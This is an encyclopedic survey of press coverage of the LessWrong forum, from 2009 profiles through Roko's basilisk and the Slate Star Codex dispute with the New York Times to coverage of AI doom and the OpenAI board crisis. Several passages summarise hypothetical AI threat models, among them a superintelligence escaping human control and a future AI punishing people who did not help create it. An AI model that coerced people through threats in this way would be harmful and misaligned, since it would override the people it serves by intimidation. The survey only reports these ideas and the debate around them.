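# Media coverage of LessWrong, from early profiles to the 2020s

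## What LessWrong is and how the press first described it, 2009–2019

LessWrong is an internet forum and community blog about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, launched it in February 2009. He had written alongside the economist Robin Hanson on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, since November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts moved to the new site, and Hanson kept the old one. The posts, known as the Sequences, are a long series of essays on how human judgment goes wrong and how to correct it. They use Bayes' theorem, a formula for how far new evidence should move a belief, as their standard of good thinking. Members of the community that formed around the forum call themselves rationalists, though they have no connection with the rationalism of Descartes. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit, now runs the site.

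The essays also introduced readers to Yudkowsky's ideas about artificial intelligence. In 2000, aged twenty, he had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He came to fear that a program able to rewrite its own code might improve itself until it far surpassed human beings, and then destroy them without malice. In the standard example, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2003, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips takes people apart for their atoms. Yudkowsky's proposed solution was to build "friendly" AI, a system that shares human values, before an indifferent one escaped human control. In Harper's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), the journalist Sam Frank wrote that Yudkowsky's Sequences "funneled lay readers into his theory of friendly AI".

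In 2010 Yudkowsky began to serialise *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction in which Harry is a scientist as well as a wizard. Frank reported in Harper's that a quarter of the 1,636 people who answered a 2013 survey of LessWrong's readers had found the site through the story. The average respondent was 27, and almost nine in ten were men. Respondents ranked unfriendly AI as the third most likely catastrophe to kill most of humanity before 2100, behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse, although people who had learned about the forum from magazines would probably have expected it to rank first.

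### Self-help manual or doomsday cult

Journalists had been writing about similar people, in a tone of amused wonder, since well before LessWrong existed. In the 1990s they covered the Extropians, who believed in continuous human improvement through technology. A LessWrong user later collected five articles about them from 1993 to 1995.

One of the earliest articles about LessWrong was friendly. In July 2011 the economist James Miller wrote in Business Insider that people could learn to be more rational, and recommended the forum as the place to learn tools such as Bayes' theorem. Miller was not a neutral source, having spoken at the 2008 Singularity Summit, the conference of Yudkowsky's institute, according to an online CV, and having given the institute money, as Miller disclosed in a 2017 book chapter. The chapter also describes the forum's purpose more openly than most hostile coverage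 does. Miller wrote that Yudkowsky created LessWrong to spread the art of rationality, and partly to persuade people to give to charity rationally, in the hope that some of the money would go to the institute, which Miller said it did.

A year later Nitasha Tiku put the New York rationalists on the cover of the New York Observer, under the headline "Faith, Hope, and Singularity". Tiku wrote that the forum was fixated on a kind of futurism "more at home in a 3D multiplex than a graduate seminar". The feature dwelt on the group's social life, including its polyamory, and called Yudkowsky "messianic". It also reported that the investor Peter Thiel's foundation had given the institute at least $1.1 million, more than four times as much as the next largest donor. Tiku did not accuse the group of being a "doomsday cult" but assumed that readers' first impulse would be to do so, writing that calling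 themselves rationalists "makes it a lot harder to dismiss them" as one.

LessWrong users disagreed about the feature in a thread titled *Article about LW*. The user who opened the thread said the article bore no resemblance to the groups in Toronto and Waterloo. Another, who knew the London and Edinburgh groups, said it didn't resemble those either, but thought it was close to how a tabloid would describe Berkeley. A third called it "exceptionally nice for a hit piece", and a fourth pointed out that "almost nothing in the piece is false", which that user found remarkable for a gossip writer covering such a subject. A New York member confirmed the cuddle piles and saw no harm in them. One user made the most serious complaint, that the reporter had come to a private party, announced on a semi-public mailing list, and talked to guests without telling them she was a reporter. Yudkowsky called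 the article tabloid trolling and removed the link to it. The user who opened the thread later restored the link, with a tag that kept it from improving the Observer's Google ranking.

Much of the thread was about Yudkowsky rather than Tiku. A donor to the institute objected that its public face discussed polyamory in semi-official places, such as the author's notes to the Harry Potter story, and so made things harder for a group that already had trouble with "phyg pattern matching". ("Phyg" is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet.) Others liked having a founder who did not tailor every remark to potential supporters, and one argued that openness was the opposite of how a cult leader behaves. Users were therefore already worried about the comparison in 2012, years before it became common in the coverage. They disputed few of Tiku's facts, but questioned how well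 a few evenings in New York could represent a forum with readers on several continents.

### Roko's basilisk

The episode that made LessWrong notorious had already happened by then, and understanding it requires a little decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10; if both defect, each gets $1; if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who follow standard decision theory get $1 each. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, under which two players who know enough about each other's reasoning can treat their choices as linked and cooperate, even if they live at different times.

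In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a threat might work in the same way as a promise. If people one day build a benevolent superintelligence, it would want to have come into existence as early as possible. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing anyone who had known about the dangers of AI and had not given every spare dollar to the cause. A person alive today who could predict that policy would have a reason to donate now. The people most exposed would be those who had thought the argument through, since only they could predict the AI's behavior well enough for the threat to affect them. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills whoever looks at it.

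Yudkowsky replied in capital letters, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for about five years. LessWrong's own reference page on the affair, *Roko's Basilisk* on the Alignment Forum, quotes his reply at length and describes what followed. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor at RationalWiki, a sceptics' encyclopaedia, added a passage about an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it, with the comment "Yes they really do believe that." The passage grew into an article. Because LessWrong's users could not discuss the matter on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a paper by the anthropologist Beth Singler on the thought experiment as a form of implicit religion, cites the deleted post through RationalWiki's copy.

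By June 2014 the basilisk story was circulating on the discussion site MetaFilter, in a post titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*. The post quoted a claim that some people had "suffered serious psychological distress" and that some LessWrong users were trying to erase traces of themselves that a future AI might use to reconstruct and torture them. In July David Auerbach introduced the basilisk to a general audience in a Slate article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

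Auerbach got a good deal right. The post, the fury and the ban were all real. He saw that the argument had no force for anyone who rejected its premises, and he reported that Yudkowsky suppressed it without believing that such a machine existed or ever would. Yudkowsky later gave a similar explanation on Reddit, writing that Roko's scenario was obviously wrong, but that some unknown variant might work and spreading such ideas benefited nobody. In places, Auerbach's version fits Yudkowsky's original 2010 comment better than Yudkowsky's own explanation does. In that comment, Yudkowsky wrote of "a genuinely dangerous thought" and warned that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil. The natural reading is that the idea itself alarmed him.

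Forum members objected mainly to Auerbach's next claim, that at least some of them believed all the premises, and to the subtitle, which asked why techno-futurists were "so freaked out". Rob Bensinger answered in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), which also announced the end of the ban. He noted that anyone with a few points of site reputation could publish on LessWrong, and that the other commenters had promptly rejected Roko's argument. They did so for several reasons. Once the machine exists, punishing people for their past conduct uses up resources and gains it nothing, so it would do better to let people believe in the threat and never carry it out. No human knows enough about a future AI to be in the position the argument requires, and an agent that firmly ignores blackmail gives nobody a reason to try it.

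Bensinger's second and more damaging correction concerns what Roko was arguing for. RationalWiki, and later Business Insider and others, presented the basilisk as a reason to help build the AI or to send money to those who would. Roko had instead argued that nobody should build a machine to Yudkowsky's design if it would behave like this, and sided in the comments with "the mob with pitchforks". Bensinger found no cited example of anyone using the argument to raise money. Still, he put much of the blame for the confusion on the forum's moderators, whose ban had kept people who knew better from correcting it.

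The basilisk seems to have caused a handful of people real distress, but these accounts don't show that it frightened the community as a whole. Auerbach wrote that, by Yudkowsky's account, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. That may rest on a remark Yudkowsky made elsewhere. The comment in which he announced the deletion supports a smaller figure, since it quotes Roko's report that one person at the institute had suffered "terrible nightmares". A commenter under Bensinger's post also remembered one badly upset person, who was prone to anxiety and obsession. There were probably a few more. The editor who started RationalWiki's article has explained that it was meant to replace individual emails to people who were worried by the basilisk even though they knew it was silly. Gwern, a prominent LessWrong user, acknowledged that "a few" members took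 it very seriously. The forum has a stake in the question, but the Alignment Forum page is correct that the articles alleging wider belief offered no evidence apart from the ban.

The correction never became as well known as the story. In 2018 the story returned to the news because Elon Musk and the singer Grimes had bonded over the same basilisk pun. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* used their romance to explain the argument to newcomers. As late as July 2026, a blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, repeated Auerbach's claim that several users were near breakdown.

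### Longer visits

Other reporters spent days with the rationalists, usually at workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that started with funding from MIRI and for a time shared its Berkeley offices. Coverage of the workshops tended to be more favorable. The Wall Street Journal's *More Rational Resolutions* described one in Ossining, New York, where 23 participants learned "goal factoring" and other techniques for sticking to plans, and presented these techniques as a way for readers to keep their New Year's resolutions.

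Frank's Harper's article is the most searching of these accounts. It began with a chance meeting at a futurist congress in New York in June 2013, where Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute, drew Frank into conversation. A month later Frank interviewed Yudkowsky in Berkeley and then attended a long-weekend CFAR workshop at the Rose Garden Inn, which Lightcone later bought and turned into its conference site, Lighthaven. Men outnumbered women by about three to one. One participant, a German student who had come to stop procrastinating, put the chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion at about 30 percent. A co-founder wept during the closing speech out of gratitude to Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist of cognitive bias. A Google scientist who worked on neural networks called the group "the nicest people you'd ever meet" but wondered whether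 effective, rational people would be there at all.

Frank reported no consensus among researchers that an intelligence explosion was possible or that a heroic team of rationalists was the best defence against one, and attributed MIRI's support at least as much to Yudkowsky's rhetorical gifts as to technical skill. Frank also made a political criticism of the group's outlook that did not depend on whether Yudkowsky was right about AI. Frank had been arrested at Occupy Wall Street and was looking for people who wanted to remake the world. Frank found joy and an appetite for testable ideas at the workshop, but almost everyone there found politics upsetting and steered the conversation back to mathematics. Vassar believed that only about one person in three thousand still had the skills of reason. Frank saw this as elitism and rationalism as "a failure of the imagination".

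LessWrong's users split over the article much as they had over Tiku's. One thought it the best piece yet on the subculture. Others objected to the descriptions of grimaces and ill-fitting jackets, and to the way Frank left the Google scientist's doubt unanswered before walking outside. Frank commented in the thread, disowned the headline ("apocalyptic libertarians") and admitted having no good answer to the mixture of universalism and elitism that Frank had found so bothersome in Berkeley.

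Jennifer Kahn attended a CFAR workshop for her 2016 New York Times Magazine article, *The Happiness Code*. The article poked fun at the participants, one of whom ended a conversation with a bow and the words "I will allow you to disengage", while another claimed to be "part Vulcan". Readers in a LessWrong thread headed *Link* found the article "mostly quite positive" about the training but less favorable to Yudkowsky, whom Kahn called "compulsive and rather grandiose". Kahn supported this description with quotations in which Yudkowsky expected the world to end at any moment and hoped to save most of humanity. One user noticed that the quotations dated from 2001 or earlier, when Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens and LessWrong was still eight years away. That makes them weak evidence of what CFAR was teaching in 2016. The magazine's own commenters worried more about the price, and some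 compared the workshop to est, an expensive self-improvement course famous in the 1970s. One LessWrong user asked, more usefully, why CFAR did not publish its success rates and how many people had asked for refunds.

By this time the press had an established image of Yudkowsky as a brilliant crank. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, published in Scientific American, John Horgan introduced Yudkowsky alongside Francis Collins, the geneticist who believes in the resurrection. Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's prose and considered it part of the charm. Horgan admitted that an earlier interview, in 2008, had gone badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

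The fullest account of LessWrong published that decade was Tom Chivers's 2019 book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. Chivers, a former science correspondent at BuzzFeed, spent time among rationalists in California. The title refers to the paperclip argument, that a machine could be dangerous because it is indifferent to people rather than because it hates them. Chivers took the argument seriously and explained it at length. He also used the community's surveys, whereas magazine writers had relied on impressions from a weekend. In a 2016 survey, 664 of 3,060 LessWrong users (21.7 percent) identified as effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 percent had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. Chivers concluded that the two groups were closely connected, which earlier features had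 mostly missed.

Chivers also wrote about the community's enemies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the book counts as a rationalist, quoted the passage in *Book Review*, a post on his personal blog. In Aaronson's summary of the conflict, the community was disproportionately male and comfortably off, and many of its members held progressive values but suffered "extreme anguish" when asked to put those values ahead of the truth. Their critics, he wrote, routinely denounced anyone with a link to an ideological enemy. According to Chivers, the first big dispute broke out on Aaronson's blog at the end of 2014. By then, much of the community's conversation had moved from LessWrong to another blog, Slate Star Codex, where its worst quarrel with a newspaper began.

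## The Slate Star Codex dispute with the New York Times, 2020–21

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had been a popular contributor to LessWrong, started Slate Star Codex in February 2013. He wrote long posts about medicine, social science, politics and AI under his first and middle names, omitting his surname, Siskind. By 2020 the blog had about 600,000 page views a month, according to Gideon Lewis-Kraus in the New Yorker article *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (2020). Its admirers included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In early March 2020 Alexander urged his readers to prepare for a catastrophe, and he soon concluded from the medical literature that masks were probably useful, contrary to official American advice at the time.

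Cade Metz, a Times technology reporter who often wrote about AI, began reporting on the blog after one of its readers suggested the story. Alexander later dated the paper's interest to early 2020, but the conversations he and others described took place in June. Aaronson recalled in *A grand anticlimax* (2021) that Metz told him the rationalists' early warnings about covid were part of why he wanted to write about them. Aaronson spent many hours answering Metz's questions and urging others to talk to him. By Alexander's account, Metz promised a "mostly positive" piece but said that he had discovered Alexander's surname and that Times policy required him to print it.

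On Monday 22 June Alexander deleted all 1,557 posts and published a new one in their place. Alexander (2020) admitted that he had not "always done great" at keeping his surname secret, but said he had at least kept it out of the New York Times. He reasoned that there would be no story without a blog. He asked readers to write politely to the paper's technology editor, and suggested that important people in tech mention their standing. The Washington Free Beacon reported as fact that Metz's refusal had put Alexander's "livelihood and life in danger".

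About 513,000 people read the post, and within days more than 6,000 people had signed a petition to the Times, among them Altman, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Singer. Alexander had not named the reporter, but Balaji Srinivasan, a former venture capitalist, did so on Twitter about three hours after the post went up, and later urged people in tech to stop speaking to the paper. Metz and his editor received many angry messages, and Metz later wrote that the blog's readers had shared his address and phone number. Some of Alexander's supporters decided that the Times wanted to punish him for disliking paywalls, or for defending a professor accused of racism.

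The Times published nothing that summer. Alexander left his clinic, set up his own low-cost practice, and in January 2021 started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack, where he gave his full name. His first post there, *Still Alive*, was conciliatory. He told readers that their conspiracy theories were false and that he did not think Metz had set out to attack him. He also apologised for giving the paper so little warning, and for directing hundreds or thousands of emails to an editor's work inbox, having wrongly imagined that the editor had unlimited staff to sort them. He thought the Times had dropped the article, but it appeared three weeks later, on 13 February, as "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

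### Printing the surname

Alexander's main professional reason for anonymity was that patients should know little about their psychiatrist as a person. He was also anxious because, when he blogged under his real name in the early 2010s, an interviewer for a job he badly wanted found the blog and asked whether it showed he was unprofessional. He failed to get a training place that year, deleted the blog and started again under a pseudonym. He worried about safety too. He had received death threats, and one of his commenters had reported a "swatting", a hoax that sends armed police to someone's home. Alexander lived with ten housemates, including a baby and a three-year-old.

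In January Alexander conceded that none of these arguments was especially strong. He wrote that anonymity let him feel "safe and comfortable", but that he could probably have survived without it. His real objection was that the Times expected him to prove he would come to harm, when he thought a newspaper should need a compelling public interest before revealing a name. He had heard from other bloggers who feared exposure, and pointed to Richard Horton, a British police officer whose chief made him delete a prize-winning blog after the London Times identified him. Reporters who wrote to Alexander answered that much of journalism is revealing what people would rather hide, and that a writer with powerful readers has become a public figure. He rejected this reasoning even for Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin.

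Metz gave the fullest account of his side in March 2024, in a conversation with the rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis, who published it as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz argued that Alexander was worth writing about because he was influential, and that the paper would therefore withhold facts about him only for a very good reason, such as real danger in a war zone. The ethics of psychiatry, he said of Alexander, were "his issue, not mine". He also said that he had found the surname in less than five minutes, and that a newspaper that leaves out something so obvious is failing at its job.

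Alexander was worried about patients or employers who would search for his name, and he had left older material online so that a casual search would turn that up instead of Slate Star Codex. Metz started with the blog and looked for the name, so the five minutes matter less than they seem to. An article in the Times naming him would have undone Alexander's precaution at once. One reader of Davis's interview made much the same point. Another replied that patients might have a legitimate interest in what their psychiatrist publishes, which is a better argument for printing the name than any Metz offered.

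The paper's rules do not seem to have forced Metz to publish Alexander's full name, either. The Desk (2020) quoted Philip Corbett, the paper's standards editor, as explaining that no guidelines could cover every case and that editors had to balance fairness and privacy against telling readers what they knew. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander about the policy, and each explained it differently. Robby Soave complained in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* that the paper had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar situations. Alexander's supporters had already pointed out that it used pseudonyms for the artist Banksy and the podcast host Virgil Texas. Lewis-Kraus thought such cases showed clumsy use of a flexible policy rather than a secret agenda. That seems right, but the paper could also have used that flexibility to withhold Alexander's full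 name.

When Davis asked what public interest the surname served, Metz answered that Alexander was influential. That explains why the Times would want to profile him, but not what readers would have learned from his surname, Siskind. *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage, doubted that Alexander could have kept his two identities apart forever, but argued that the decision to join them should have been his. Alexander published his surname himself before the article came out, so the Times never printed it against his wishes.

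### What the article implied

Metz presented Slate Star Codex as "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". He called its style "erudite, funny, strange and astoundingly verbose" and quoted the economist David Friedman, who valued it for civil conversation between people of very different politics. He added that the voices there "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists". Much of the rest of the article concerned Alexander's more contentious posts and his links to right-wing figures. Aaronson thought its central thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He partly agreed, because some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he considered the risk worth taking.

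In the most disputed passage, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", the political scientist who proposed a link between race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*. In the next sentence, he wrote that Alexander had pointed out in a different post that Murray believes Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. Most readers would infer from these two sentences that Alexander believes this too.

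The first post gives them no reason to. The show notes to *Patrons Only*, a podcast episode on the dispute, identify it as a 2016 essay about three articles on poverty. In it, Alexander argued that a 55-year-old trucker in Kentucky probably can't learn to code, and that a guaranteed income would help him more. He named Murray as the only public figure he could think of who shared his position, in a paragraph that does not mention race.

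Still, Alexander made the agreement sound more innocent than it was when he summarized it in his reply, *Statement on New York Times Article*, as a shared view that "poverty was bad". In the original paragraph he also wrote that neither he nor Murray would "reduce all class differences to heredity", which suggests that heredity explains some of them. In 2017 he placed himself on the "hereditarian left", whose members, according to Lewis-Kraus, believe that genetic differences play a determining role in human affairs but that people ought to act as though they don't. He and Murray therefore did have something in common on genes and class, and Metz could have described it, but he wrote about race instead.

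When Davis raised the passage, Metz replied that "what I wrote was true". He added that Alexander and his community often discussed these subjects, and that the story drew on much more reporting than it included. But the complaint is about what the sentences imply together, so the truth of each one does not answer it. If Metz had better evidence of Alexander's views on race, he should have used it.

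Matthew Yglesias, one of the article's critics, pointed out that such evidence was not hard to find. In Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, he called the article "terrible" and the choice of the Murray post odd, given that Alexander had expressed "genuinely controversial views about race" elsewhere. His example was a post on charity in which Alexander calculated that the bus fares spent getting to Black Lives Matter protests could have saved ten times as many Black lives as the protests did, if the money had gone to fighting malaria. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a hostile survey of Alexander's work, quotes a more damaging remark, that he liked "both basic income guarantees and eugenics", although he thought that paying people an income only if they were sterilised came too close to coercion. If the Times had quoted passages like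 these, its readers could have judged them for themselves.

Other parts of the article have similar faults. Metz wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as something close to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replied that he had made the comparison in 2014 about a specific group of feminists, whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed it out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. Metz also noted that the blog had linked to Nick Land, a philosopher whose writing on race has been embraced by white nationalists. Soave and Aaronson replied that at the time Land was known mainly for writing about AI.

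Aaronson believed that the article contained no false statements and misled only by insinuation and omission. But Soave found what looks like an error. Metz wrote that James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired over a memo, had attributed the shortage of women in technical jobs to biological differences, "not anything else". Damore had written that such differences "may in part explain" it. The largest omission was the early warnings about covid, which, according to Aaronson, had helped to interest Metz in the rationalists but were never mentioned in his article.

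### Testing the gateway claim

In the article, Metz wrote that Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and a rationalist, felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and that she wanted him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right". Piper gave Davis a different account of the conversation. She said they had been discussing whether Slate Star Codex was a "gateway" to right-wing extremism, and she had told Metz that she disliked reporting that sets one opinion against another without finding out which is true. She had suggested looking at the blog's annual reader survey, surveys of other populations, or traffic to right-wing sites. Metz told Davis that he had checked everything with Piper before publication and that she objected only afterwards. If her memory is accurate, though, he presented her suggestions for gathering evidence as a request for special treatment.

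In the 2016 LessWrong survey, a rough guide to the community's makeup, about a fifth of users were effective altruists and 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9 percent) called themselves neoreactionary. Neoreaction is an anti-democratic philosophy whose central figure, the blogger Curtis Yarvin, also wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Lewis-Kraus described its adherents as openly wanting to restore feudalism and racial hierarchy. Alexander had published a 30,000-word attack on it in 2013, but he let its followers comment on his blog because he thought it better to refute vile ideas than to make them forbidden knowledge.

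The survey makes it very unlikely that neoreactionaries were a large part of the forum. It is much weaker evidence about whether Slate Star Codex was a gateway to more extreme politics, because it covers LessWrong instead and includes only people who chose to answer. It would miss racists who did not call themselves neoreactionaries, and anyone who had already left for more extreme sites. It also cannot show whether reading the blog changed anybody's politics. To learn that, researchers would need to question the same readers over several years and compare them with similar people who never read it.

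Metz's narrower statement, that white supremacists were among the voices on the blog, needs only a few examples to support it. Lewis-Kraus supplied one, the commenter Steve Sailer, whom he called "a peddler of 'scientific racism'". Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a book on neoreaction, goes much further. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* quotes Sandifer calling the community "extremely fertile grounds for white nationalist recruitment" and arguing that Alexander cannot claim not to know it. The quoted remarks include no count of recruits. Aaronson believed that the blog led people away from extremism and wrote that Alexander had talked some readers out of voting for Trump, but he gave no count either.

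Noah Smith, an economics writer, tested the claim about the blog's influence on Silicon Valley. He pointed out in Noahpinion that tech leaders had supported Black Lives Matter and banned Trump from their platforms after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. If the blog was spreading right-wing ideas in the industry, he concluded, the effect had "yet to show up in the data". This is a fair reply to Metz's picture of the industry in early 2021, though company policy is a crude measure of what executives privately believe.

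### Malice, habit and the New Yorker's version

Alexander believed that the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest, though three weeks earlier he had written that nobody there had borne him ill will, at least at first. Yglesias agreed with most of his complaints but found the retaliation theory too conspiratorial.

Elizabeth Spiers, a co-founder of Gawker, rejected outright the idea that the Times had set out to attack Alexander. In *My New Band Is*, she wrote that she had read and enjoyed Slate Star Codex, but that most people at the Times had never heard of it. She argued that reporters juggle several stories at once and do not plot against their subjects, and that a negative article is not necessarily a "hit piece". Spiers granted that the article failed to capture the blog's depth and had probably oversimplified for lack of space. She also thought that its critics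 had missed the point about power, since people who argue for unlimited speech seldom ask who can bear the consequences. She disputed Alexander's claim that women are scarce in tech because they lose interest early, arguing that others discourage them. Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, a technology newsletter, agreed with both Yglesias and Smith but saw less conflict between them and Metz than they did. It also welcomed a long critique of Alexander's January post by the commentator Will Wilkinson.

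The article's change of tone may have an innocent explanation. After the deletion, Alexander heard that Metz had begun interviewing people who disliked him. His press contacts told him that this need not be sinister, since the Times might have assumed he had something to hide. A reporter who proposes a friendly profile, then finds the subject's work gone and his own phone number on Twitter, will naturally wonder what he has missed. The Scholar's Stage offered another, compatible explanation. Every journalist has to choose a frame, and a former Times editor had described a newsroom in which reporters looked for stories to fit a "narrative" that editors had agreed in advance. If so, the article could have misrepresented Alexander without anyone wishing him harm.

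Lewis-Kraus's essay used much of the same material without causing the same outrage, though he also criticised the rationalists. He wrote that they had given "safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas" and that they regularly failed to reckon with power and history, which people who have mostly escaped discrimination can get away with. He called "Untitled", a long and angry post in which Alexander defended Aaronson against feminist critics, a "screed". He raised the possibility that Alexander had deleted the blog because a reporter would soon have found good reason to criticise it. He also repeated an error about Roko's basilisk that Rob Bensinger had corrected five years earlier, describing the argument as a reason to build the AI.

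But Lewis-Kraus quoted Alexander at length, explained why people admired him, and supplied context that Metz left out. For instance, he reported that readers had widely assumed Damore's memo drew on one of Alexander's posts, and that the two did overlap, but that Damore had written the memo before Alexander wrote the post. Aaronson preferred the essay to Metz's article, and The Scholar's Stage described it as the best evidence that the Times had done its job badly. Davis told Metz that people in the community thought the essay and a 2024 New Yorker article by Andrew Marantz were much fairer. Metz had not read Marantz's article, but said, without explaining why, that he "didn't think The New Yorker was fair to my point of view". Lewis-Kraus had until recently written for the Times Magazine, and had defended Metz against most of the accusations then circulating, calling the idea of a vendetta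 "ludicrous".

The dispute left many rationalists unwilling to talk to reporters. Aaronson ended his first post by promising to keep talking to them, even to Metz. Two days later, Aaronson (2021) returned to the promise in a second post, after his commenters had talked him out of it. When Davis met Metz at a protest against AI development in February 2024, friends warned that Metz in particular was "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Metz, who wrote about the rationalists again in 2025, thought events had confirmed his original judgment of the blog's importance. As evidence, he cited a mention of Slate Star Codex in OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

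## Coverage tying the forum to AI doom and to the leaders of AI companies, 2023–2026

LessWrong's users had been arguing about dangerous AI for more than thirteen years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Journalists had usually treated the subject as the forum's oddest interest. Now several large companies were trying to build the kind of system its users worried about, and newspapers wanted people who could explain what might go wrong. In early March 2023 Ellen Huet wrote in Bloomberg about the community's influence and its abuses. Three weeks later Yudkowsky made his own case about the dangers of AI in Time.

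Yudkowsky (2023) wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in response to an open letter in which Elon Musk and others had asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He thought this was far too little, and wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no end date and no exception for governments or armies. He argued that countries that joined the ban should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it, and to run some risk of nuclear war. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone, including children, would die.

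A reporter raised Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* at a White House press briefing, and the historian Niall Ferguson took up its warning in a BusinessWorld column, *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023). Ferguson had come across Yudkowsky years earlier while researching a book on catastrophes, and repeated his joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Effective altruists were less comfortable with the essay. In the comments on a copy posted to their own forum, one objected that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. Many retellings left out that Yudkowsky had proposed the strikes as a way to enforce an international agreement, though the omission is easy to understand given how starkly he had put the point.

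### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two days later it made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive. About nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within the week. Taylor (2023) reported in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement* that Shear was "deeply pleased" with the result.

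OpenAI's board explained so little that reporters looked for its motives in its members' beliefs. Tom Chivers, who had published a book about the rationalists four years earlier, wrote Semafor's *What we've learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023). It introduced rationalists simply as people who worry that AI could destroy the world, a definition that fits many people who have never read LessWrong and leaves out the forum's interest in reasoning. Chivers wrote that the board had fired Altman "for reasons thought to be related to" such worries, but that there were still rumours about the exact cause. He was more certain that the affair had made rationalists and effective altruists easy to mock, and he quoted the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had noticed sceptics saying, more loudly than usual, that it would discredit both groups forever.

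404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* reported that Emmett Shear appears in Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* as a Quidditch player who falls off a broomstick. Shear had tweeted that the cameo was a birthday gift and that he had reread the book in 2022. On a podcast, he had said he accepted the logic of Yudkowsky's argument and put his "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, at between 5 and 50 percent. The reporter admitted to not having read the 660,000-word book. Gizmodo repeated the story and added that rational thinking in the book is largely a metaphor for AI, although 404 Media had said that the book was not explicitly about AI safety.

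404 Media concluded that the choice of Shear made sense because OpenAI's board consisted mainly of people terrified of an AI apocalypse. Its evidence was uneven. Helen Toner was an avowed effective altruist, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main charities. 404 Media listed Adam D'Angelo with them but said only that he ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Neither 404 Media nor Semafor quoted a director on why the board had acted.

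There is better evidence that safety was not the reason for Altman's removal. A technology analyst's column, republished by Today in the Markets as *The 'AI doomers' have lost this battle*, pointed out that the board had accused Altman of lying and then refused to say what it meant. When Shear took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, although Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that Shear then threatened to quit unless the directors told him their reasons. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a law firm's review, which found that the directors had stopped trusting Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The review does not settle the matter, because OpenAI commissioned it and published only the summary.

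Altman's honesty was still the issue in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of him in the New Yorker, with a headline about whether he could be trusted. The Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) covered possible fraud, safety problems at OpenAI and Altman's dealings in the Gulf. Lawfare's outline of the episode does not mention the rationalists.

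Beliefs about AI may still have mattered. A director who thinks a product could kill everyone has more reason than most to mind being misled by the man in charge of it. But that is a plausible guess about two or three people, and a much weaker claim than that a movement tried to take over the company.

### Founders, staff, donors and the origin of the fear

Other articles claimed more broadly that LessWrong had shaped the whole AI industry. In the New Statesman essay *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) called Yudkowsky one of the key figures "providing the intellectual underpinnings" of the industry. Yudkowsky wanted the industry stopped, but a review of his 2025 book in the newsletter Transformer said his warnings about the power of AI had proved "intoxicating" to the people they should have frightened, including Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders.

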